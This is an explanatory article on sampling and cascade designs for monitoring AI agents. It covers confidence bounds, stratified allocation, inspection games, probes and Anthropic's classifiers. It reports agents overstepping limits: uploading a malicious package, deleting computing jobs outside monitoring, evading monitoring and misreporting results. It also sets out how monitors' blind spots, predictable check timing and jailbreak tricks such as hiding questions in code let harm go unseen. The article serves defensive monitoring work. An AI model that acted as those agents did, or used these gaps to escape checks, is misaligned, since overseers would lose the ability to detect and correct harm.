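Reviewers who find no real harm in a month's flags can't conclude that there was none. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) made the same point to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because some surgeons were reporting no deaths or even no complications in their series of operations. They recommended a formula that they credit to Hanley. If an event hasn't occurred in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its probability is 3/n. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can therefore rule out a death rate above about 3 percent, but not one of 2 percent.

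The 3 in this "rule of three" comes from the detection formula. If each case has probability p of showing the event, the probability that none of n cases shows it is (1 − p)^n. This probability falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996. For the 200,000 trajectories in the running example, the limit is 15 harmful trajectories per million.

The rule of three assumes that the sample is a negligible part of all the cases. A monitor that has read a fifth of the month's million trajectories can set a slightly lower limit, because only the other 800,000 remain uncertain. If M of the million were harmful, a random fifth would contain none of them with a probability of about 0.8^M, which is 5.5 percent for 13 harmful trajectories and 4.4 percent for 14. With perfect recall, a clean result is therefore compatible with up to 13 harmful trajectories at 95 percent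 confidence. The correction grows with coverage. If the monitor reads half the traffic, the rule of three gives a limit of 6 and the finite version gives 4.

With recall of 0.8, the limit rises from 13 to 17, one less than the 18 cases needed for 95 percent detection. Eighteen harmful trajectories would produce a true flag at least 95 percent of the time, so a month without one rules out 18 or more at that confidence level. Recall must also account for reviewers, who may dismiss a true flag. If they recognise nine out of ten, the effective recall is 0.72 and the limit is 19.

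An upper limit is also a poor estimate of the true rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using the 95 percent limit as a cautious estimate can backfire in later calculations. They recommend starting with a prior probability distribution based on what is already known about the event, then updating it with the new data.

Suppose an organisation's earlier experience is equivalent to having seen about one harmful trajectory in 100,000, or 10 per million. After 200,000 clean readings, its estimate falls to one in 300,000, or 3.3 per million. If the earlier experience was equivalent to one in a million, the same readings lower the estimate only from 1 to 0.83 per million. Both estimates are far below the limit of 15 per million, so an organisation that hired staff to handle 15 incidents a month would probably hire too many.

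Combining several limits increases the error. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that combining probabilities from the rule of three makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5 percent level. If the million trajectories come equally from five products, and the monitor reads 40,000 from each and finds no harm, the rule gives an upper limit of 75 harmful trajectories per million for each product. Adding the five limits gives a total of up to 75 harmful trajectories, while pooling the 200,000 readings gives up to 15. The pooled figure is right for the organisation as a whole, but it can't show that any one product is as safe as the average.

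All these bounds apply only to the traffic from which the sample came. Anthropic found the first three of its incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search used to assemble those transcripts had missed a set of tests that also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident, which no bound based on the 141,000 transcripts could have accounted for.

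Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a simple scan to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. With that much coverage, recall is the main uncertainty, and finding four known cases is only weak evidence about it. A search with recall of only 0.47 would find all four 5 percent of the time, so the result is compatible with missing just over half of such incidents. The known incidents may also be easier to find than others, since earlier searches had found them.

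### When the monitor keeps missing the same thing

A monitor that misses a behaviour once will often miss it again. It may fail to recognise one kind of fraud or always accept one excuse, in which case it will miss every instance. The formula doesn't account for this, because it assumes that the monitor has an independent chance of catching each instance.

Two hypothetical monitors both have recall of 0.7 on a test set. One misses at random, with a 70 percent chance of detecting any harmful trajectory it reads. The other detects 70 percent of harmful behaviours every time it reads them and never detects the remaining 30 percent. The table gives the probability that each monitor detects a behaviour at least once.

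| Sampling rate | Occurrences of the behaviour | Monitor that misses at random | Monitor blind to 30 percent of behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 10 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 40% | 10 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 100 | over 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 100 | over 0.99 | 0.70 |

The monitors are equally likely to catch a harm that happens once, but the blind monitor's chance of catching a recurring harm never exceeds 0.7, however much the organisation samples. The strong monitor in the running example could have the same problem. If it always missed the same fifth of behaviours, its chance of catching at least one of ten cases would be 0.71 instead of 0.83, and would not reach 0.95 however many cases there were. Real monitors probably fall somewhere between missing cases at random and always missing the same behaviours. Running a monitor several times on the same test cases gives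 a rough idea of where it falls, since random misses should vary between runs.

In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while its reasoning included the claim that its environment was a simulation. The offline monitor had access to this reasoning, treated the claim as true, and flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions. Checking more of those actions would mostly have produced more misses. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the share it flagged rose to about 50 percent.

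Always removing the reasoning wouldn't have worked either. In another incident, the monitor flagged an internal research model's run because the model wrote that it had caused harm. The monitor didn't flag the user's messages, tool calls or tool results, and Anthropic thinks it would probably have missed the incident if the model hadn't written about the harm.

Comparing one monitor with another cannot reveal harm that both miss. The 78 percent that Zhang and colleagues report is agreement with a stronger classifier, so harmful conversations that both monitors missed don't lower it. They also report that self-assessment uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, which suggests that what it misses differs at least in part from what they miss.

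Blind spots can also come from how a tool works or where it runs. The simplest version of GWP-ASan cannot guard a block of memory larger than one page, the fixed unit in which an operating system manages memory, so it will miss overflows in larger blocks at any sampling rate. The ai.rud.is commentary describes an agent at Anthropic that worked outside the monitoring system and deleted many computing jobs, which people discovered from the damage. Sampling monitored agents at a higher rate would not have helped, because none of this agent's activity was sampled.

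Within the monitored traffic, an organisation can raise the ceiling on its chance of catching a harm by dividing its budget between different monitors. Suppose two monitors use the same compute, each always recognises 70 percent of behaviours, and the behaviours one misses are unrelated to those the other misses, so both miss only 9 percent. One monitor reading 20 percent of trajectories has the same 0.14 chance of catching a one-off harm as two monitors that each read a different 10 percent. If the harm occurs ten times, the pair's chance is 0.71, compared with 0.62 for the single monitor. For very frequent harms, the pair's chance approaches 0.91, compared with 0.70.

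Two monitors built on similar models may share most of their blind spots, which would shrink this advantage. Even if their blind spots were identical, the pair would do as well as the single monitor on the same budget.

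## Choosing which events to check

Uniform random sampling gives a run that looked up a phone number the same priority as a run that changed a customer database. Most organisations know enough to choose better. They can favour high-stakes runs, where the agent has broad permissions, can take irreversible actions, or has access to secrets. They can also favour runs that already look suspicious, perhaps because a model that uses little compute gave them a high score, or runs they would learn the most from checking.

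Ranking events by stakes has different weaknesses from ranking them by suspicion. If stakes are judged by an agent's permissions, which the organisation sets before the run, the agent can't lower its priority by wording its messages innocently. But all agents with the same permissions get the same priority, whatever they do. Suspicion scores can separate them, but a scorer that fails to recognise some kind of harm will always rank it last.

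Engineers who monitor ordinary software often choose events by how often they occur. This was the most common criterion for deciding what to record in the 64 papers that Mertz and Nunes surveyed. One method they describe samples each piece of code at a rate inversely proportional to how often it runs, so that rarely used code still gets recorded. For agents, this would mean checking almost every use of a rarely used tool. It would work badly for catching a leak by email if the agents send email all day.

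### Ranking groups by harm caught

Suppose an organisation sorts its trajectories into groups and can't tell in advance which ones within a group are worse. For each group, let p be the probability that a trajectory is harmful, v the severity of the harm, r the monitor's recall and c the cost of a check. The expected harm caught per dollar is:

priority = p × v × r / c

To catch as much expected harm as possible, the organisation checks everything in the highest-priority group, then everything in the next group, and so on until the budget runs out. No other plan catches more expected harm, because moving any of the budget to a lower-priority group always reduces the amount caught.

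In the running example, suppose 50,000 of the million monthly trajectories have access to production systems (the live systems that customers use), 250,000 write code and 700,000 only read. Of the ten harmful trajectories, four are in the production group, four in the code group and two in the read-only group. The rate of harmful trajectories is then 80 per million in production, 16 in code and 2.9 in read-only. If severity, recall and compute per check are equal across the groups, the monitor should check production trajectories first.

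The cost of each check can change the order. If production trajectories were six times as long, each production check would cost $0.60 instead of $0.10, and a dollar spent on the code group would catch 1.2 times as many harmful trajectories as a dollar spent on production. Production would still come first if harm there were more than 1.2 times as severe as in the code group, which seems likely. The cost of a check should also include reviewing false alarms, so a group with many false alarms may move down the ranking.

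Severity has no natural unit, but a rough scale such as 1, 10 and 100 may be enough. The rule uses only the order of the groups, so an error matters only if it changes that order.

### When the estimates are wrong

With 200,000 checks, the ranking rule covers all of the production group, 60 percent of the code group and none of the read-only group. At a recall of 0.8, it catches an average of 5.1 of the ten harmful trajectories. Moving 10,000 checks from code to read-only reduces coverage of the code group to 56 percent, raises coverage of the read-only group to 1.4 percent, and lowers the average to 5.0. Uniform sampling catches an average of 1.6.

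This advantage depends on knowing where the harm is. If one harmful trajectory is in production, one in code and eight in read-only, the 100–56–1.4 plan catches 1.3, while uniform sampling catches 1.6. If all ten are in read-only, the plan catches 0.1.

Even in the one-one-eight case, the concentrated plan has a 90 percent chance of catching at least one harmful trajectory, compared with 83 percent for uniform sampling. It is very likely to catch the one in production, while uniform sampling isn't very likely to catch any particular one. An organisation that mainly wants an early warning might therefore prefer the concentrated plan.

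Every group should keep some random checks, because otherwise the organisation would never find out if its ranking was wrong. Here they mean about 0.1 fewer catches per month, but they provide limited information. If the 10,000 read-only checks find nothing, there could still be about 260 harmful trajectories in that group at 95 percent confidence. A small random share could reveal that a planted instruction had hijacked hundreds of read-only agents, but it couldn't distinguish two harmful trajectories from eight. A 95 percent chance of catching at least one of eight would take 273,000 checks in that group alone, which is more than the whole budget.

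### Measuring how common harm is

An organisation may also want to know how many harmful trajectories there are, for instance to see whether a new model has made things worse. The best split for this purpose is Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. It gives group h the following number of checks:

n_h = n × N_h S_h / (N₁S₁ + N₂S₂ + …)

Here n is the total number of checks, N_h is the size of group h, and S_h is the standard deviation within it. For a yes-or-no outcome with a small probability p, S_h is about √p. In the example, a production trajectory is 28 times as likely to be harmful as a read-only one, but Neyman allocation samples production at only about √28 ≈ 5.3 times the rate, because the sampling rate is proportional to S_h.

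The split is less extreme because each extra check in the same group improves the measurement less than the one before. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) explain in *TS-Neyman* that one more check in a group that already has n_h of them reduces the relevant part of the variance by N_h²S_h² / [n_h(n_h + 1)]. The next check should go to the group where this reduction is largest. If checks use different amounts of compute, the number in each group should be proportional to N_h S_h / √c_h, where c_h is the compute used per check in that group.

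When a plan samples groups at different rates, the raw number of finds is misleading. The 100–56–1.4 plan finds about five harmful trajectories in 200,000 checks. Someone who treated those checks as a uniform sample would estimate 31 in the million, about three times the true number.

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator corrects this by weighting each harmful trajectory found by the inverse of its sampling probability. One found in production counts as 1, one in code as about 1.8 (1/0.56), and one in read-only as 70. The sum of these weights estimates how many harmful trajectories the monitor would have flagged if it had read everything. Dividing that sum by the monitor's recall estimates the total number of harmful trajectories.

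Suppose reviewers confirm three finds in production and two in code. The weights add up to 6.6, so the estimate is 8.2 harmful trajectories. One more find in the read-only group would raise it to about 96. These estimates average out to the true number over many months, but most will be somewhat low and a few will be far too high. A group with no checks can't contribute to the estimate, which is another reason to check some events at random in every group.

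The table compares the plans. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true total of ten. Its values hold if harm follows the original four-four-two split and the organisation knows its monitor's recall.

| Plan | Production | Code | Read-only | Caught if split 4, 4, 2 | Caught if split 1, 1, 8 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 7.2 |
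| Mostly high-risk groups | 100% | 56% | 1.4% | 5.0 | 1.3 | 13.4 |
| Neyman | 68% | 30% | 13% | 3.4 | 1.6 | 5.8 |

The Neyman plan looks like a reasonable compromise. It catches twice as much as uniform sampling when the organisation's beliefs are right, and about the same when they are wrong. But a standard error of 5.8 on a total of ten is too large to show whether harm rose by half from one month to the next.

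Neyman allocation also requires standard deviations that nobody knows beforehand. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which compares ways of dividing a budget for auditing language-model answers, notes that the ideal version isn't directly usable because it depends on the results of the audit. The usual substitute is to estimate the standard deviations from a small pilot sample. But *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a finding by Cai and Rafi that noise in a small pilot can make the resulting split less efficient than dividing the checks equally.

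This problem is worse when harm is rare. A pilot of 1,000 code trajectories has a 98 percent chance of containing no harmful ones. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and a rule that used this estimate without adjustment would stop checking the group.

In tests by Morikawa and colleagues, rules that relied on small pilots sometimes had more than ten times the error of the ideal allocation. Their method keeps a probability distribution for each group's variance, draws a random value from each, and puts the next check where it would help most if those values were correct. Groups with few checks have wide distributions, so they still receive some. On a set of online comments, the method's error was within about 8 percent of the ideal allocation's and 7 to 14 percent lower than with equal allocation. Harm at a rate of ten per million is a harder case, since thousands of checks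 may not find one example.

### Combining suspicion with random sampling

A suspicion score can guide a random sample without deciding the result. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe such a system at Pinterest in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. Each day, it estimates what share of views went to content that broke a given policy. An item's chance of selection is proportional to:

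views × (score^γ + ε)

The score comes from a model that predicts violations, and the exponent γ controls how strongly the sample favours high scores. The small constant ε keeps every item's chance of selection above zero. A language model labels the selected items, and the system weights them by the inverse of their selection probability. For the same number of labels, using the score increased the share of violations in the sample 6 to 11 times, depending on the policy.

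Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, raising γ from 0 to 1 made the confidence interval 46 percent narrower, and raising it to 2 narrowed it by about another 15 percent. At 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1. When γ is that high, a violation with a low score is almost never sampled, and it gets a very large weight when it is.

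When they also tested worse scores, the average estimate stayed within 0.3 percent of the truth, but in the severe case the confidence interval became 63 percent wider. A system that uses scores only to catch harm has no comparable protection. If its scores get worse, it catches less harm, and the drop looks the same as if harm had become rarer.

Pinterest uses these labels only for measurement. The US Internal Revenue Service audits a random sample of tax returns to estimate how much tax people fail to pay, and a second set, chosen by risk, to recover money. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) tested whether a single set of audits could do both. They used records of the random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate choosing 600 tax returns a year from more than 10,000.

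| Way of choosing returns | Underpaid tax found | Average error in the population estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% |
| Mostly highest predicted, some random | $41.3 million | 6.1% |
| Random within risk groups, favouring high risk | $41.5 million | 0.4% |

Always auditing the most suspicious tax returns found the most money but gave the worst estimate. Henderson and colleagues report that making only 10 percent of the audits random reduced the estimate's error by a factor of more than 2.5. The three targeted methods did not differ significantly in the amounts they recovered, so the random audits may have reduced the amount recovered only slightly.

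Sampling within risk groups and applying Horvitz–Thompson weights nearly eliminated the average error, but estimates for any single year varied about twice as much as they did with fully random audits.

Choosing 10 percent of checks at random would probably help agent monitoring less than it helped the audits. About 47 percent of the random audits found an underpayment of at least $200, which gave the prediction model plenty of examples to learn from. But in the running example, 20,000 random checks would find a harmful trajectory only about once every six months.

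### Choosing which steps to read

If a monitor can read only some of the steps in a run, it also has to choose which ones. Reading a second step is wasteful if it repeats the evidence in the first. *AgentSoV* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with methods adapted from those factory engineers use to decide where to place sensors on a production line. The approach is meant to find where a failed run went wrong, whether work passed between several agents or through many steps of a single agent.

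AgentSoV divides a run into stages and converts each stage's output into a few numbers, such as a count of failed tool calls or a compressed representation of the text. It then fits a linear model to successful runs:

state = carry-over × previous state + effect of new input + fault + noise

measurement = visible part of the state + noise

The state is a hidden set of numbers describing the work at one stage, and the measurement comes from that stage's output. The carry-over is a matrix describing how much of an earlier problem persists, so the model can predict how a fault at any stage would change later measurements. To explain a failed run, AgentSoV searches for the smallest set of faults that would produce the observed deviations.

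With a limit on the number of stages to measure, it picks the set with the largest value of:

log det(sum of the stages' information matrices + ηI)

Each information matrix describes how clearly a stage's output reveals the possible faults. The small constant η keeps the calculation stable. The determinant grows most when the chosen stages reveal different faults.

For example, suppose a system can fail at retrieving facts or at reasoning about them. Stages A and B each provide 4 units of information about retrieval, and stage C provides 3 units about reasoning. With η = 1, the determinant for A and B is (1 + 8) × 1 = 9. For A and C it is (1 + 4) × (1 + 3) = 20. The method therefore chooses A and C, although C provides less information than B.

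Zhang and colleagues tested the selection on two sets of runs. The Magentic-One set has 94 runs of a system in which a coordinating agent directs specialists such as a web surfer and a coder. The BFCL set has 164 runs of a single agent calling tools. With every stage measured, AgentSoV identified the faulty step in 39.3 percent of failed Magentic-One runs and 37.5 percent of failed BFCL runs. The best of three methods of prompting GPT-5.5 identified it in 31.5 and 16.5 percent, respectively.

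AgentSoV was as accurate on Magentic-One when it measured only 10 percent of the stages as when it measured all of them. On BFCL, it had to measure more of the stages to do well. Whether a few measurements are enough therefore depends on how much a system's stages repeat one another, which a designer would have to test.

Measuring more can even make attribution worse. In a third set of runs, five agents passed work through a network, and hiding the outputs of either of two agents improved attribution because those outputs obscured the signs of a fault.

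These results support choosing steps that complement one another, but they don't show that a monitor can find harm by reading a tenth of a run. Even on runs that had already failed, AgentSoV explained most of the failures incorrectly. Those failures were mistakes such as incorrect arguments and missing tool calls, and a deliberate attack might not leave similar traces. If the monitor always checked the same stages, an attacker would also know which ones to avoid.

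### When the inspected party can react

So far, we have assumed that the checks don't affect where harm occurs. But a user who learns which runs the organisation checks can move the misuse elsewhere. In the three-group example, a user who knew the sampling rates and could do the same damage from any group would choose the read-only group, where the chance of a flag is 1.1 percent.

Game theorists study this situation as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party follows the rules. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) survey applications to arms control, auditing and environmental surveillance.

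Avenhaus (2004) gives an example in *Applications of Inspection Games*. A passenger can pay a fare f or travel without a ticket and risk a fine b. If inspectors check a passenger with probability p, dodging the fare costs p × b on average, so the passenger has no reason to prefer either choice when p = f/b. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, inspectors would reach that point by checking 5 percent of passengers.

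The calculation only works if passengers can't tell when a check is coming. In Munich, the real figures roughly matched the formula, but inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors.

In a more general version, someone gains d from a violation that goes undetected and loses b from one that the inspector detects. A violation has a negative expected gain if the probability of detection is above d / (b + d). Uniform sampling in the running example detects a given harmful trajectory with probability 0.16, so the penalty b has to be at least 5.25 times the gain d to deter violations. In the read-only group under the concentrated plan, it would have to be about 87 times the gain. If the organisation always checked the first 200,000 runs of the month and users knew it, they could wait until those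 checks were over, and no penalty would deter them.

Avenhaus reports that inspectors in these games should put more effort into groups where violations are more profitable, and that violations also concentrate there. An organisation can therefore check production agents more often than others, provided that nobody can predict which runs it will check in any group it only samples.

Hiding the timing of checks also makes them more effective. Avenhaus considers a violation whose value grows until someone detects it, with one check during the year and a thorough inspection at the end. If checks never err, deterrence requires a penalty of half the gain from a full year's violation when the inspected party can see whether the check has happened, but only about 37 percent of that gain when it can't. Selecting finished runs from the log has this advantage because it doesn't cause a delay that an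 agent or user could notice.

A limited budget creates another problem if people can tell when it has run out. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) studies an inspector who has fewer checks than periods and faces someone who can count the checks. With one check for ten runs and a penalty equal to the gain from a violation, the inspector should check the first run with probability 1/11. While the check remains unused, the probability rises with each run, reaching 1/10 for the second, 1/3 for the ninth and 1 for the tenth. The inspector can follow this schedule without knowing whether earlier violations succeeded.

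If the inspector commits to such a random schedule, the other party obeys the rules as long as checks remain, but after the last check it can break them without being caught. An organisation that visibly uses up its monthly budget by the 20th therefore leaves ten days in which misuse is safe.

All of this assumes that the inspected party has something to gain, dislikes the penalty and adjusts its behaviour to the risk. Those assumptions fit a person who could lose an account better than they fit an AI agent. Shutting down or retraining an agent is a penalty only if the agent acts to avoid it, and an agent that causes harm by mistake isn't weighing risks.

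The assumptions are simplifications even for people and states. *Inspector Leadership* observes that inspected parties obey the rules in the vast majority of cases and that both sides want to avoid false alarms, so treating inspection as a pure contest is questionable. *Inspection and crime prevention*, by Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, replaces the calculating violator with people who copy strategies that seem to work for others. This may better describe users who share a successful trick, and perhaps models whose training rewards behaviour that went undetected.

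Unpredictable checks are useful even where deterrence fails. An agent can behave differently when it recognises a check even if it doesn't fear a penalty, and some coding agents in the Transluce study seriously evaded monitoring. If the organisation draws its sample after the runs have finished, using random numbers that the agents can't access, an agent can't restrict its bad behaviour to the runs that nobody will read. It can still hide evidence within a run, which lowers the monitor's recall however the organisation chooses its sample.

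## Cheap checks on everything, expensive checks on a few

Permissions can't distinguish one production run from another, so a monitor has to read every run to rank them, and on a limited budget that monitor has to use little compute. In a cascade, it passes only the most suspicious runs to a second monitor that uses more compute and makes fewer mistakes.

### Cost and recall

In the running example's combined plan, the small monitor scores every trajectory for one cent, and the strong monitor reads the top tenth for ten cents each. The average cost per trajectory is:

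cost = c₁ + e × c₂

Here c₁ is the price of the cheap check, c₂ the price of the expensive one, and e the escalation rate. In the example, the cost is $0.01 + 0.1 × $0.10 = $0.02 per trajectory, which uses the whole $20,000.

The cascade flags a harmful trajectory only if the small monitor passes it on and the strong monitor then recognises it:

recall = r₁ × r₂

The first factor, r₁, is the share of harmful trajectories that the small monitor passes on, and the second, r₂, is the strong monitor's recall on the ones it receives. If the small monitor ranks 90 percent of the harmful trajectories in its top tenth and the strong monitor flags 80 percent of those, the cascade's recall is 0.72, compared with 0.16 for random sampling with the same compute. On average, the cascade catches 7.2 of the month's ten harmful trajectories, and random sampling catches 1.6.

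The strong monitor's recall on escalated trajectories may not be exactly 0.8. If both monitors miss the same harm, the strong one can catch most of what it receives, and the cascade's recall could reach 0.8. The cascade's recall could fall to 0.7 if the small monitor tends not to escalate the cases that the strong one would have caught.

False alarms are harder to predict. If the strong monitor's 1 percent false positive rate also held for the 100,000 escalated trajectories, reviewers would get about 1,000 false alarms a month, half as many as with random sampling. But the small monitor escalates the harmless trajectories that look most like harm, such as authorised security tests, and the strong monitor may wrongly flag these too. In the worst case, the escalated tenth includes all 10,000 harmless trajectories that the strong monitor would flag in the full million. A designer should therefore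 measure the strong monitor's false positive rate on escalated trajectories, because the rate on a random sample could be as low as a tenth of that.

### The break-even point

If the budget per trajectory is B, random sampling with the strong monitor reads a share B / c₂ of trajectories. A cascade on the same budget has B = c₁ + e × c₂. If the strong monitor's recall is the same either way, the cascade catches more harm when:

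r₁ > e + c₁ / c₂

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.1 + 0.1, so the small monitor only has to pass on more than 20 percent of the harmful trajectories. Choosing a tenth of all trajectories at random would pass on 10 percent of the harmful ones, so the small monitor has to do just over twice as well as chance.

This gets harder on a smaller budget, because the small monitor still costs $10,000 to run on everything.

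| Monthly budget | Read by the strong monitor when sampling | Read by the strong monitor in a cascade | Harm the small monitor must pass on | Compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 50% | 40% | over 50% | 1.25 times |
| $20,000 | 20% | 10% | over 20% | 2 times |
| $12,000 | 12% | 2% | over 12% | 6 times |
| $11,000 | 11% | 1% | over 11% | 11 times |

An organisation with only $10,000 could still run the original cascade on a random half of its trajectories. This would give a recall of 0.36, compared with 0.08 from running the strong monitor on a random sample.

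A small first-stage monitor that does no better than chance wastes half the budget in the example and lowers recall to 0.08. If the first stage escalates every uncertain item rather than a fixed share, a poor monitor uses more compute instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a near-chance first stage will escalate 90 to 100 percent of items, which removes the compute savings.

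A system can also escalate the cases where the expensive check is likely to help most, rather than the most suspicious or uncertain ones. In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) train an extra small model to predict how much the expensive check would improve on the cheap one. Over much of the budget range, this worked better than escalating the most uncertain cases. This makes sense because some uncertain cases are as hard for the expensive monitor as for the cheap one, so escalating them achieves nothing.

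### A cascade on agents' tool calls

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports results for a cascade that checks the actions of the company's coding agent before they run. Both stages use the same model and read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The first stage outputs yes or no in a single token and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the action before deciding. The cascade saves compute by generating fewer tokens. Reading the prompt again adds little, because almost all of it is cached by the time the second stage runs.

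| | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The harmless actions were 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents. The harmful ones were 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what its user had allowed. Recall was 0.934 for the first stage and 0.83 for the full cascade, so the second stage recognised about 89 percent of the harmful actions it received. It also cleared about 95 percent of the harmless actions it received. Because the second stage can only clear actions the first has stopped, adding it reduces false alarms but can't raise recall.

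With only 52 harmful cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. It could also be higher, because Anthropic took the cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it, which leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

Simple rules let the agent read files and edit those in the project directory without a check by either stage of the classifier. Similarly, *StepShield* (2026) uses rules to settle 74.2 percent of agents' steps without a language model. Such rules save a lot of compute, but an agent could write malicious code into a project file and Anthropic's classifier wouldn't check the edit. Anthropic relies on people being able to review those edits later through version control.

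Recall can fall further if people make the final decision. In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or refused the agent's actions. The experimenters replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests refused about 5 percent.

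Those testers were busy with other work, so trained reviewers reading flagged trajectories would probably do much better. But if reviewers dismissed half of the true flags in the running example, the cascade's recall would fall from 0.72 to 0.36.

### Measuring what the cascade never reads

In a cascade, the strong monitor never checks a trajectory that scores below the cut-off. If the small monitor always gives one kind of fraud a score that low, the cascade misses every case of it. An overall recall of 0.72 may therefore mean 0.8 for most kinds of harm and zero for the rest, and you can't tell from the flags alone which kinds are missing.

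An organisation can look for these misses by sending the strong monitor a small random sample of the trajectories that the small monitor didn't escalate. Within the $20,000 budget, it could escalate 90,000 trajectories instead of 100,000 and use the other 10,000 readings for a random sample of the remaining 910,000. It would probably lose little recall, because the trajectories it stops escalating are the least suspicious of the top tenth.

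The random slice works well for common misbehaviour. Suppose agents misreport their results in 20,000 trajectories a month, about the 2 percent rate that Zhang found for serious cases, and the small monitor sends 18,000 of them to the strong monitor. The strong monitor flags 80 percent of those, or 14,400. The random slice contains about 22 of the 2,000 that the small monitor missed, and the strong monitor flags about 18. Each represents 91 trajectories, for a total of about 1,640. The small monitor therefore catches an estimated 14,400 / (14,400 + 1,640), or 90 percent, of the misreporting trajectories, plus or minus about four points. The strong monitor's own recall cancels out as long as it is the same for both groups.

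Rare harm is much harder to measure. If the small monitor misses one harmful trajectory in a month, the slice has only about a 1 percent chance of including it. If the slice contains no harmful trajectories, the small monitor could still have missed up to about 340 that month, at 95 percent confidence. After a full year of such slices, it could still be missing up to about 28 a month, three times the nine it is supposed to pass on.

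### Probes

The small monitor takes half of the budget in the example. A company that runs its own models can replace it with a probe, which uses almost no compute. A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers that each layer of the model computes as it processes each token, and they represent features of the text so far. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm.

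The model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra work is the probe's own arithmetic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) work this out in *Constitutional Classifiers++* for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe on every layer does one multiplication and one addition for each activation, which comes to 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

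Running many probes at once can also take little compute. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) ran 1,000 tiny activation-based classifiers on the same server and kept 97 to 98 percent of the server's normal throughput.

If the first stage costs almost nothing, c₁ / c₂ drops out of the break-even formula, and the cascade is the better choice whenever the probe ranks trajectories better than chance. In the running example, the full $20,000 would then pay for the strong monitor to read the most suspicious fifth of trajectories instead of the top tenth.

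A company that buys access to a model through an API usually receives only text, so it can't build probes for that model. Probes are also hard to apply after a run has finished. At two bytes per number, storing all the activations in the 46-layer example would take about 19 gigabytes for a trajectory of 50,000 tokens, while the text takes a fraction of a megabyte. To try a new probe on old runs, a company would normally have to run the text through the model again.

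### Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier Anthropic system that used separate models to check every prompt and response, with the aim of stopping jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give information it should refuse. The researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content (the "constitution"), used a language model to generate examples of each, and trained two classifiers on them. One classifier checked the prompt, and the other scored the response at every token so that it could stop the model partway through an answer.

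In automated tests about chemical weapons, the model blocked 95 percent of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14 percent without them. The classifiers raised the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent and its refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier prototype refused about 44 percent of traffic.

Attackers later got around this design by scattering a harmful question through a block of computer code, or by telling the model to answer in code words that looked innocent without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues responded with a single classifier that reads the response together with the prompt. It was more robust but used 50 percent more compute, so they turned to cascades.

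The table compares the systems on compute, ordinary traffic refused, and serious vulnerabilities found by people paid to attack them. A vulnerability counted as serious if one strategy got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative compute | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
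| One classifier reading both | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of a probe and a classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

In the cascade of two classifiers, the smaller one read everything and escalated about 10 percent of traffic to the other, which was about three times its size. The compute formula puts the smaller classifier's share of the compute at 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.1), or about 77 percent, which matches the reported figure. Reducing the compute used by the larger classifier would have saved little, so the next big saving had to come from the smaller one.

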